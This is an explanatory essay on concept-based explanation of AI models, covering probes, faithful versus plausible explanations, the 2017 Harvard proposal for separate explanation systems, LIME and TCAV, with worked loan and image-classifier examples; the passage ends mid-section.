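# Explaining AI models in human terms: learning the concepts and checking that the explanation is true of the model

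## What it means to explain a model in human terms

Explaining an AI model in human terms means describing how it reached an output using words people already know, such as "low income", "striped" or "bone spur". Most current models are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through long chains of arithmetic on unnamed numbers. Interpretability, also known as explainable AI, is the field that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Concept-based explanation is the part of the field that works with a list of named properties. Someone has to choose the names and connect them to the model's numbers, usually through examples, and then do the harder job of checking whether the resulting explanation is true of the model.

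### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans, and the network turns an applicant down. The network receives the applicant's income, debts, dates of past jobs, missed payments and postcode as numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers from the layer before to produce a new list, which researchers call the layer's activations for that input. The last layer produces a single score, and the bank refuses applicants who score below a cut-off. No programmer decided what the 212th number in the fourth layer should stand for, and it may well not match any concept people have a name for.

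A concept is a property that a person can recognise and name, such as "low income". "Unstable employment" is also a concept, even though the file doesn't record it and a loan officer would have to infer it from a series of short jobs. The concept vocabulary is the full set of concepts available to an explanation system, and its explanations can use only these. If the vocabulary has no concept for the applicant's neighbourhood, no explanation will mention the neighbourhood, however much the postcode affected the model's decision.

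One common way to connect a concept to the network is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. For example, loan officers mark which of a few thousand old files show unstable employment. An engineer runs each file through the network, records the activations h at some layer, and fits a weight for each activation and a constant b so that the weighted sum w·h + b is high for the marked files and low for the rest. Someone must name the property first. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists this as a limitation, because probes mainly help people who already have some idea of which properties might matter.

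### One decision or the whole model

"Explain the model" can mean describing the whole model or explaining one decision, usually called "global" and "local" explanation. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) points out that one can explain gravity, or how to bake a cake, without referring to any particular falling object or cake. People who ask about a decision generally want the reasons for that one outcome. A bank might truthfully report that its network weighs missed payments more heavily than anything else, but this would not help an applicant who has never missed one. The same vocabulary can serve both kinds of explanation, as it does in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025).

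Doshi-Velez and colleagues want an explanation of a single decision to show how much a given input influenced the output. A loan applicant may want to know the main factors in the decision, whether a higher income would have changed it, or why a neighbour with the same income got the loan. The comparison with the neighbour can reveal that the bank relied on income to different degrees in apparently similar cases, which a list of factors would hide. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that people might object to this even though a bank may properly treat income as decisive.

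Explanations also differ in whether they are planned before or after the model is trained. A post-hoc explanation is one for a model that was trained without regard to being explained, as when the bank trains its network to predict repayment and adds the probes later. The alternative is to build the model around the concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue for building explanation in. They point out that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing in it pushes the activations to divide into meaningful units, and post-hoc methods have to search for a structure that training did not encourage. Their company, Guide Labs, builds inherently interpretable models and so has an interest in the argument, but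 the observation about training seems right.

A model designed to provide explanations doesn't necessarily provide true ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise". Their example is attention, the weights many language models use to combine information from different words. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several groups tested them and cast doubt on that view.

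### Faithful and plausible

The two main virtues of a good explanation are plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. These usual definitions come from a paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, who credit earlier writers with the terms.

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that their income was too low for the sum requested. The applicant does earn little, so any loan officer would find this reason convincing. But if doubling the income in the file doesn't change the refusal, while changing the postcode to one across the river gets the loan approved, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Now suppose the bank says instead that it refused the loan because the application arrived at three in the morning. Nobody would find that a convincing reason to deny credit, but it could be exactly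 right if the network had learned a link between night-time applications and default, and the bank would badly need to know about that link.

Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to the model may be the worst kind. For example, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take the attached reasons for the model's own. They also warn against judging an explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps users. A system could highlight random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its prediction.

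*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tests whether the findings that medical language models cite actually drive their answers, by removing those findings. Of 156 cited symptoms, 19.2 percent drove the answer. Anatomical findings had the highest rate among the reported categories, at 31.8 percent of 170. In one case, a model correctly relied on heart anomalies and two diagnoses, but it also cited the mother's substance use, which made no difference to the answer. These percentages may somewhat understate how often cited findings matter, because when several findings point to the same diagnosis, removing any one of them can leave the answer unchanged. Even so, a doctor who took the cited symptoms as the model's reasons would often have been wrong.

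An explanation also has to do more than mention the right factor. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that, in tests on loan applications, the model Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes mentioned an applicant's demographics and added "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a remark doesn't show whether the demographics affected the decision.

### What the label means and what the output depends on

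Faithfulness splits into two questions, and a method can do well on one while failing the other. Madsen and colleagues make the split easy to see by defining a concept as a pair: a variable that the model computes with, and a description that a person reads. Semantic faithfulness asks whether the description fits the variable. Causal faithfulness asks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts when someone changes the variable. (They spell both out in five formal conditions.)

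Their example of a semantic failure is a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Turning it up or down has exactly the predicted effect on the output, so the causal claim is correct, but the label "sports" misdescribes what caused the effect. In the bank's network, a variable labelled "low income" might also carry some information about the applicant's neighbourhood. The bank could then report the variable's contribution to the score with perfect accuracy and still mislead the applicant.

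An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, when the label is correct but the model's answer doesn't depend on it. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a bird classifier that reports "has red plumage" for every picture of a cardinal. The report is true each time, but the answer "cardinal" actually comes from the crest. The team also measured how severe this failure can be in a concept bottleneck model that predicts 112 visual attributes and uses them to choose one of 200 species. The model got 97.7 percent of the attributes right. The team then set each attribute to "absent" in turn and recorded how much the output changed. Attributes the bird actually had accounted for only 41.6 percent of the change, and the rest came from attributes already labelled absent.

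That is odd, because switching off something that is already off should have almost no effect. Mistakes explain part of it, but at 97.7 percent accuracy there are only two or three per picture. Presumably the small numbers behind the "absent" attributes also carried information. Rountree and colleagues were promoting a rival design, which scored 91.3 percent on the same test. It is built so that an absent concept contributes nothing, so the comparison favours it a little. They also reported a weakness in their own method. When they corrupted 10 percent of the concept labels used to train a network that steers one aircraft behind another, the share of the effect that ran through the concepts actually present fell from 97.3 to 71.6 percent. Accuracy at recognising the concepts stayed at about 96 percent, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

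### Finding a concept in the activations

The same gap affects probes. If a probe reads "unstable employment" off the bank's network with 90 percent accuracy, that shows the information is present in the activations, but not that it counts against people in the network's decisions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that such information can be a leftover from earlier processing that later layers never use. The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with unstable employment, such as youth.

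Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this with an experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained some networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using about 70,000 pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They trained other networks on an equally large sample of pairs with mixed tenses. Then they probed both groups for tense, where guessing would score 50 percent. In one typical architecture, the probe reached 82.9 percent on the network trained on mixed tenses and 82.8 percent on the one trained only on past-tense pairs.

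Much of that came from the networks' ready-made initial word representations, which already contained information about tense. When the team started from random ones instead, the scores dropped to about 63 percent, which was still above chance and nearly the same for both groups. In another test, the networks had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers scattered the letter "c" at random through half of the strings. The probe could detect which strings contained a "c" well above chance, even though the letter was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information. The networks of 2020 were tiny by today's standards, so current models would probably hold more of it.

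For the bank this cuts both ways. An auditor who can read applicants' sex off the activations has learned that the network has the means to discriminate, which is worth knowing, and Barez and colleagues count such audits among the proper uses of probing. Whether the network does discriminate is a separate question, and answering it takes some interference with the network. One technique, amnesic probing, removes from the activations whatever lies along the probe's direction w:

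h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The remaining layers then run on h′ instead of h. If the loan score changes, this is evidence that the network was using the removed information, provided the removal didn't damage other concepts. If the score doesn't change, we can conclude little, because the network may also store the same information elsewhere.

### Why every check is indirect

An engineer can check a probe for unstable employment by comparing its outputs with the loan officers' labels. There are no such labels for checking the statement "the network refused this applicant because of unstable employment", because people rarely know independently what the network's reasoning was and can't judge it by eye. As Jacovi and Goldberg remark, if people understood the model that well, they wouldn't need the explanation. Sun (2026) concludes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*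 that all measures of faithfulness are therefore proxies. Each rests on its own assumptions, and their results can differ across tasks and models.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for modest expectations, because an explanation simplifies and so will differ from what the model did on some input. A critic who looks hard enough can therefore refute any method with a counterexample. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. Most of the evidence about faithfulness comes from four kinds of check.

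- Interventions: a researcher changes something and sees whether the output moves as the explanation predicts. The change can be to the input, as when the audit in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compared a language model's mortgage decisions for applicants with Black-sounding names and for others with the same credit score. It can also be internal, as in the tests that *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) surveys, where an evaluator artificially activates a feature to see if its label predicts the effect. Sun cautions that an altered input may be unlike anything the model met in training.
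- Random baselines: the researcher runs the same method where there is nothing to find. A probe that scores 90 percent on unstable employment is much less impressive if it also scores 85 percent on labels handed out by coin toss. Barez and colleagues call the difference between the two scores selectivity.
- Models with a planted answer: engineers train a network on invented loan files in which only the postcode predicts repayment, confirm that it relies on the postcode, and see whether the explanation method finds this out. Success there may not carry over to networks that nobody rigged.
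- Comparison with human labels: this is a reasonable way to test whether "unstable employment" means what it says. As a test of the reasons for a decision it mostly measures plausibility, since an honest explanation of a badly reasoned refusal would disagree with the loan officers and get a low mark for it.

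## The 2017 Harvard proposal for separate explanation systems

An early proposal for regulating AI also relies on changing a model's input and watching its output. In 2017, a working group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society considered whether AI systems could explain their decisions as well as US law requires people to explain theirs. Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist, and Mason Kortz, of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, led the write-up of more than a dozen meetings between lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. Doshi-Velez and colleagues concluded that AI systems usually could, and recommended holding them to the same standard as people for the time being. Under that standard, a company couldn't avoid a duty to explain its decisions by having a machine make them, and manufacturers wouldn't have to add explanations to products like toasters.

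The 2017 Harvard proposal was to build a second system alongside the AI to produce the explanations. The AI itself could remain secret and as complicated as its designers liked.

### What the law asks for

US law varies a lot in when it requires an explanation. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, for example, but nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness. The working group found that the law is much more consistent about what an explanation must contain. It should answer at least one of three questions the refused loan applicant might ask: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why similar cases had different outcomes or different-looking cases had the same outcome. Asking about the main factors can confirm that a custody ruling took the child's interests into account, or that a prosecution ignored race. Asking whether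 a change would have mattered helps most when a fact has both proper and improper uses. The group's example was race in college admissions.

In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues adopted these questions as their test of whether an explanation of a single decision is useful.

None of the questions is about the decision-maker's inner workings. People explain their decisions without describing the signals in their neurons, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues think an AI system's decisions can likewise be explained without tracing the flow of bits through it. They therefore distinguish explanation from transparency, which means a company can explain a decision without revealing trade secrets.

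### A readable rule for one decision

The AI takes an input x, such as a loan application, and makes a prediction ŷ. The explanation system then produces a readable rule, e_x, for that application. The rule takes the same kind of input and makes its own prediction ỹ. The rule counts as faithful if ỹ equals ŷ for the original application and for slightly altered versions of it.

The proposal combines local explanation with counterfactual faithfulness. A local explanation gives a rule that only has to cover one case and similar ones, so a bank can refuse one applicant over payment history and another over income. Counterfactual faithfulness is the group's term for causal faithfulness when someone changes the facts of the case. For example, an applicant who is told that income decided the matter, and who then gets a raise, can reasonably expect a loan. The explanation only has to hold for related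 cases, so one about a frail, elderly patient should carry over to a similar patient who is less frail, but need not apply to a young cancer patient.

Researchers already had a way to produce such rules. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which makes thousands of altered copies of an input and collects the model's prediction f(z) for each copy z. It then looks for a simple weighted sum g, with only a few factors in it, that makes this total small:

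Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, so the fit matters most for those copies. The factors with the largest weights in g become the explanation.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have changed a decision instead of giving them a rule. They would tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They caution, however, that a raise may come with a new job, which would also change other entries in the applicant's file.

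A rule lets anyone who can run both systems measure how often the two agree. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that a regulator could then require explanations for some proportion of decisions, or only in certain contexts, and let the AI use more complex logic in the few cases that need it.

### One application in 100 versions

Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000. With the rest of the file held fixed, the bank's network approves a loan if income minus half of debts is at least £27,000. This applicant's figure is £25,000, so the network refuses. The explanation system, which has no access to that formula, produces the rule "approve if income is £32,000 or more, otherwise refuse". This rule always matches the network's decision for someone who owes £10,000.

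An engineer tests it on 100 versions of the application, combining ten incomes from £26,000 to £35,000 with ten debts from £6,000 to £15,000. The rule and the network agree on 87 of them. These are the 13 failures:

| Debts | Incomes at which they disagree | Rule | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6,000 | £30,000, £31,000 | refuse | approve |
| £7,000 | £31,000 | refuse | approve |
| £8,000 | £31,000 | refuse | approve |
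| £11,000 | £32,000 | approve | refuse |
| £12,000 | £32,000 | approve | refuse |
| £13,000 | £32,000, £33,000 | approve | refuse |
| £14,000 | £32,000, £33,000 | approve | refuse |
| £15,000 | £32,000, £33,000, £34,000 | approve | refuse |

The list is more useful than the score because it clearly shows that the rule leaves out debts. The first row is also relevant to why similar cases get different decisions. A neighbour who earns the same £30,000 but owes only £6,000 gets the loan, and "income below £32,000" can't explain the difference. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) measures this as sufficiency. If a system justifies a decision by citing a property, other cases with that property should get the same decision. For instance, if a classifier labels a photo "savannah" because it contains a zebra, it should give every photo containing a zebra the same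 label.

The engineer could also have chosen other versions to test. Here is the same rule on three sets of 100, next to a dummy rule that refuses everyone:

| Versions tested | Income rule agrees | "Refuse everyone" agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Income and debts each within £1,000 of the original | 100 | 100 |
| The set above | 87 | 65 |
| Same incomes, debts from £0 to £45,000 | 66 | 80 |

The perfect score in the first row is uninformative, because the network refuses all 100 versions and any rule that always refuses would match it. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in LIME by searching for a nearby input that gets the opposite decision and explaining the model's behaviour around that input instead. In the last row, the income rule does worse than the dummy.

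Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes reporting scores relative to a stated reference of this kind:

skill = 1 − (disagreement of the rule) / (disagreement of the reference)

The income rule's skill relative to the dummy is 1 − 13/35, or about 0.63, on the middle set and 1 − 34/20, or −0.7, on the widest. It is undefined on the narrowest set, where the dummy's output always matches the network's.

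Burger found similar effects with trained models. In one experiment, Burger fitted simple rules to a small neural network around 50 borderline inputs. The average squared difference between the rule's probability and the network's was 0.054 over all the test points but 0.109 close to the input, where an explanation matters most. Only 4.3 percent of the test points were that close, so the overall average mostly reflected behaviour further away.

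The altered inputs can also be impossible. When Burger added random noise to five numerical entries in census records, about 73 percent of the results broke a physical constraint, mostly because capital gains or losses were negative. Most people have zero for both, and symmetric noise pushes each below zero half the time, so one would expect at least one to be negative in about 75 percent of cases.

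A good agreement score also doesn't establish which factors mattered most. For each of 250 people, Burger took nearby real records and shuffled the entries between them before fitting a rule. Compared with rules fitted to unshuffled records, the top factor changed for 16 to 20 percent of people, while agreement with the model barely moved. Some of this is noise, since drawing a fresh sample without shuffling changed the top factor for 8 percent. Wachter and colleagues show that a factor's estimated effect can even reverse, by plotting a curve whose best straight-line approximation at the same point slopes upwards over one range and downwards over another.

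A regulator's requirement of "90 percent agreement" is therefore weak unless it also names the changes to test. An average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. An average of 95 percent could mean that every applicant gets a rule that is right 95 percent of the time, or that one applicant in 20 gets a rule that is always wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, avoid this problem by setting a tolerable error rate for each explanation and then counting the share of people whose explanation exceeds it.

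Explanations can also be less faithful for some groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how well explanation models agreed with the original models, by sex or race, on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice. Agreement differed by up to 7 percent between groups, and was up to 21 percent below average for disadvantaged groups. Retraining the explanation models to balance the groups narrowed some gaps but didn't close them. A law that required faithful explanations "most of the time" could still allow failures to be concentrated among the people who most need its protection.

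### Same predictions, different calculations

A rule can match a model's predictions and still describe the wrong calculation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both factors are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with. A second model could therefore use race to reproduce most of the predictions, and the resulting "explanation" would be that someone is likely to be arrested because they are Black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and inferred that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin would rather call such models "summaries of predictions"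 than explanations.

The Harvard test can catch this error, but only if the examiner changes the right inputs. If the examiner changes a defendant's race but not the age or criminal record, the second model's prediction may change, while the original's can't. If the examiner instead runs both models on the files of other real people, the models may agree almost everywhere, because race and criminal record vary together. So the most realistic test inputs are bad at separating correlated factors, and the inputs that do separate them may look unlike anything the model normally receives.

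A dishonest company could exploit this. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a company can change how its model treats unusual inputs without changing how it treats ordinary customers. A bank that expected the race test could train its network to pass it this way.

Even without cheating, a company can get more convenient explanations by choosing which model to use. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the same diabetes data, and the models agreed on 94 percent of predictions. But a standard method for dividing credit among the inputs gave different explanations for a patient on whom the two models agreed. Both explanations might be correct, since the models are different. An examiner would struggle to argue that the company should have picked the model with the less convenient explanations.

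Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that a rule can match a model's decisions without reflecting its internal calculation, and argue that this doesn't matter legally. To find out whether race played an improper role in a loan decision, an examiner can change only the applicant's race and see whether the decision changes. If it does, no further information is needed for the applicant's legal case, though the company may want to find out whether bad data or a bad algorithm was responsible.

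For a single decision this seems right. If two models gave the same answer to every possible application, no applicant could do better under one than under the other. But nobody tests every possible application. The internal difference matters when an applicant's circumstances fall outside the tested range, as with debts of £40,000 in the example above. It also matters when two factors that were correlated no longer are, perhaps because the bank expands into a new region, and when engineers have to repair the model. And testers can't check whether race affects the decision by changing the entry for race if the file has no such entry and the network infers race from the postcode.

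### Terms fixed before and after the event

That last problem arises because the inputs to an AI system may be pixels or tens of thousands of medical codes, while legal questions are about terms like age, gender or diabetes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider translating the inputs into such terms a key technical challenge, because it generally takes a large amount of labelled data. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a missing term. If a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", an explanation based only on which patches of the picture are present can't identify the sepia tone as the reason.

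Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect relatively few difficulties if lawmakers specify the terms in advance. Engineers can train the system to recognise each term, much as medical researchers had already built algorithms to identify diabetes from patient records. Checking counterfactuals can still be hard. To show that a face-recognition lock doesn't discriminate by gender, an examiner would need a second face that differs only in gender, and it isn't obvious what such a face would look like.

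In a lawsuit, the relevant terms usually emerge only after the event. A loan officer on the witness stand can answer a new question, such as whether an applicant's age affected the decision, but an explanation system that has never learned "age" can't answer it without new training data. Without records of applicants' ages, nobody can work out which other entries served as proxies for age either.

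The group therefore recommends that companies measure the traits they must not use. AI systems can reconstruct age, gender and social class from shopping habits, so withholding a trait from a system doesn't ensure that the system won't rely on it, as people often assume it does with human decision-makers. An auditor can detect such a reconstruction only by comparing it with the real trait. Doshi-Velez and colleagues want the law to let companies collect protected traits, but only to check the system. Without that restriction, a bank might prove that its network ignores race while an employee looks up the applicant's race and combines it with the network's recommendation.

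### Remedies for a missing term

The simplest remedy is to keep records. People can usually give reasons for a decision later if someone sues, although their memories are unreliable and they may feel pressure to give acceptable reasons. An AI system keeps no records unless its designers arrange for it, and they may prefer to delete data to save space or protect privacy. But if they store the inputs, intermediate steps and outputs, an examiner can reconstruct the decision exactly and test how changes would affect it. Wachter and colleagues add that the bank must also preserve the state of the model at the time, since a later version might decide differently.

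Engineers who have the records may be able to train a stand-in for the missing term quickly. This should work for "unstable employment", which loan officers can infer from the bank's files. It is much less promising for a trait the bank never recorded, because the engineers would need outside data or would have to estimate the trait, which would introduce errors. The two sides could also agree on an acceptable proxy, perhaps with a third party's help, or settle the dispute with evidence other than explanations.

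If all this fails, courts can do what they already do when evidence is missing, which is to draw inferences against the party that should have been able to provide it, or hold that party liable for unreasonable record-keeping. That seems fair if a bank deleted its files, but it is harder to justify if the bank never asked about race because it thought asking was improper. This is another reason to settle the terms early.

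Finally, Doshi-Velez and colleagues want policymakers to issue guidelines to ensure that explanation systems are faithful to the AI. Progress has been slow, at least in banking. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), still describes the limited explainability of complex models as a significant challenge for regulators. According to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, existing standards for managing model risk cover explainability only "at a very high level".

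### Statistics, proofs and outside examiners

Doshi-Velez and colleagues don't think explanation is always the right tool. It costs money, which hurts small companies most, and designers may choose a less accurate model because it is easier to explain. They compare explanation with two alternatives.

Statistical evidence measures how a system performs overall. It can show that an aircraft landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots, or that a bank approves more men than women when other factors are equal. Some kinds of discrimination are visible only in aggregate data. But aggregate data can't establish what went wrong in one applicant's case, and some bad outcomes may have to occur before there is enough of it. Theoretical guarantees are stronger where they exist. People trust encryption because of mathematical proofs, and they can trust a lottery that provably follows a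 fair procedure without an explanation of each number drawn. Such proofs require a complete formal description of the problem and the solution, which nobody has for a fair loan decision. The group thinks explanation is best suited to problems like this, where the goals are hard to specify in advance and the inputs may contain mistakes.

Bordt and colleagues object that a bank and a refused applicant have opposing interests, so the bank will choose explanations that are hard to contest. An outside examiner would have to query the model to check the explanations, and could use the same access to test it for discrimination directly. This is a good argument against relying on e_x to detect discrimination, and the Harvard group's own race test doesn't need a rule. The argument is weaker against giving explanations to applicants, who still want to know why the bank refused them in particular.

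Outsiders who can't query the model have a much harder time checking its explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a group of customers who pool their decisions and explanations. To check one person's rule, the group needs other customers whose files fall within the region the rule covers. Suppose the files have ten unrelated entries and one customer in ten is close enough on each. Only one customer in ten billion is then close enough on all of them, so the group would need more customers than there are people on Earth to expect a single match. They conclude that auditors of complex systems need more access to the model, and add that even a rule with few errors could mislead people in some other way.

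Cryptography may allow some checking without that access. In Yadav and colleagues' system, a bank first commits to a fixed set of model weights without revealing them. It then sends each applicant a decision, a LIME explanation and a mathematical proof that it computed the explanation correctly from those weights. This prevents the bank from using one model to decide and a more acceptable one to explain. The bank also can't hand-pick the altered applications, because the applicant supplies some of the randomness used to generate them. In tests on fairly small models, the proof took at most a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. The proof only guarantees that the bank followed the procedure, so the applicant could still receive a rule that leaves out debts.

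## Testing an image classifier for a concept defined by examples

The Harvard group worried about terms that come up only after a decision. In the same year, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), an easy way to add a word to the vocabulary for explaining a finished network by collecting examples of it. An analyst who wants to know whether stripes push an image classifier towards the answer "zebra" needs a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The classifier doesn't need retraining, and its makers don't need to have labelled anything as striped.

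This method combines the probe from the first section with a test of whether the network's output responds to what the probe found, which a probe alone can't show.

### From striped pictures to a score

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations h at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the striped pictures' activations from the random ones. The direction v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side and scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector for stripes.
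4. Take a zebra photo x and calculate whether a tiny step along v would raise or lower z(h), the zebra score that the remaining layers compute from the activations.
5. Repeat this for all the zebra photos and report the share for which the step raises the score.

In symbols, the sensitivity of a single photo is a directional derivative:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [z(h + εv) − z(h)] / ε = ∇z(h) · v

The TCAV score is then

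TCAV = (number of zebra photos with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photos)

Suppose the layer has only two activations, h₁ and h₂, the zebra score is z = 3h₁ − h₂², and the stripes direction is v = (0.8, 0.6). The gradient of z is (3, −2h₂), so S = 2.4 − 1.2h₂. Here are five zebra photos:

| Photo | h₂ | S | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.80 | yes |
| B | 1.0 | 1.20 | yes |
| C | 1.5 | 0.60 | yes |
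| D | 1.9 | 0.12 | yes |
| E | 3.0 | −1.20 | no |

The TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8. For photo A, moving the activations 0.1 along v raises the zebra score by about 0.18. Photo D is one-fifteenth as sensitive as photo A but counts just as much, because the TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. A TCAV score near 1 means the direction raises the class score for almost every photo, near 0 means it lowers the class score for almost every photo, and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. The TCAV score is a global explanation, which means it describes how the network treats zebra photos as a group.

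Kim and colleagues tried the method on two widely used image classifiers. As expected, stripes mattered for classifying zebras and red for fire engines. The concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons, although neither network had a label for gender. For dumbbells, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to identify arms as the most important concept tested.

The analyst also chooses which images to contrast with the concept's examples. A classifier trained to tell stripes from random photos might succeed by detecting any repeated texture. In many experiments, Kim and colleagues therefore contrasted each concept with related concepts, for example stripes with dotted and meshed textures.

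### Directions learned from random pictures

A linear classifier will find some direction between any two sets of pictures, even if both are random. Zebra photos resemble one another, so a meaningless direction could easily raise the zebra score for most of them by chance. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train the stripes direction many times, typically 500, with a fresh set of random pictures each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses a more direct baseline, comparing the concept's scores with those of directions trained on random pictures alone.

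The test does catch errors. At one layer, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, and the test rejected it. But only the random pictures change between runs. If most of the striped pictures show animals on grass, all 500 directions will partly represent "grass", and the result will still be highly significant.

### Captions planted in photographs

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom of each. The reliability of these captions varied from network to network. With no noise, every cab had the caption "cab". At a noise level of 30 percent, each caption had a 30 percent chance of being replaced by a random word such as "rabbit". A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

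The team then tested each network on photos without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had been using the picture. For TCAV, they built one direction from ordinary pictures of each class and another from captions on a background of shuffled pixels. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the picture concept had a high TCAV score in each. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption. Accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the picture concept.

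Kim and colleagues also asked 50 people to answer the same question using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. The participants correctly picked the more important of picture and caption 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This result is damaging for saliency maps, but it doesn't show that people would do better with TCAV, since the participants didn't see TCAV scores.

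The caption test was also fairly easy. Both candidate concepts had appeared in the networks' training data, and shuffling the pixels made them simple to separate. Kim and colleagues used graphs to compare the scores with the accuracies and did not report a number for the error. A harder test would include a concept that wouldn't help the network with its task. Nearly a decade passed before Rane and colleagues, discussed below, ran such a test on skin photos.

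### Grading eye disease

The original paper's medical example is a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to signs that doctors use to diagnose that grade and a low score to one they don't. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and its use of these aneurysms may well be the reason. The doctor who advised the team wanted the network to put less weight on them. Here the network's mistakes are better evidence that the explanation is true of the network than agreement with a doctor, which mostly tests whether the explanation is plausible.

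Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, ran a similar study on another network. For each of six signs, they used 45 photos with the sign and 45 without, and balanced the other signs between the two groups. They drew 20 different contrast sets per sign and calculated scores on 50 test photos per grade. Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, ranked highest for grade 1, which matches the diagnostic criteria.

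For grade 2, the highest-ranked sign was a small-vessel abnormality that doctors mainly associate with grade 3. The network may confuse the grades, since it was right 81.2 percent of the time overall but only 62.3 percent when each grade counted equally. Or the direction may partly mean "badly diseased eye", since photos with this abnormality probably come from sicker patients even after the balancing. We can't tell from a TCAV score whether the fault is in the network or in the direction.

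### Layers, companions and positions

Nicolson and colleagues studied three ways these directions mislead. They generated pictures of coloured and textured shapes, with classes such as "striped triangles", so that they would know the correct answers.

The result can depend on the layer tested. For one class, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although probes could recognise shapes with over 93 percent accuracy at every layer. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0, where the layers split evenly between positive and negative influence, to 1, where they all agree. The average was 0.84 for the artificial pictures and 0.87 for a standard photo classifier. These averages are fairly good, but 23 and 14 percent of the individual scores were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest.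 Different layers may represent different aspects of a concept, so conflicting results could each be right for their own layer. An analyst who tests only one layer would miss an opposite result at the next.

Concepts that occur together become entangled. In one version of the pictures, only triangles could be red. Red then had a high TCAV score for "striped triangles", a class whose definition doesn't mention colour. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score misleading, because the network classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles correctly and so was unlikely to be using red. I'd want — 

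as any examiner should — to see the same triangles repainted blue before accepting that. Every red shape was a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence and still get every picture right.

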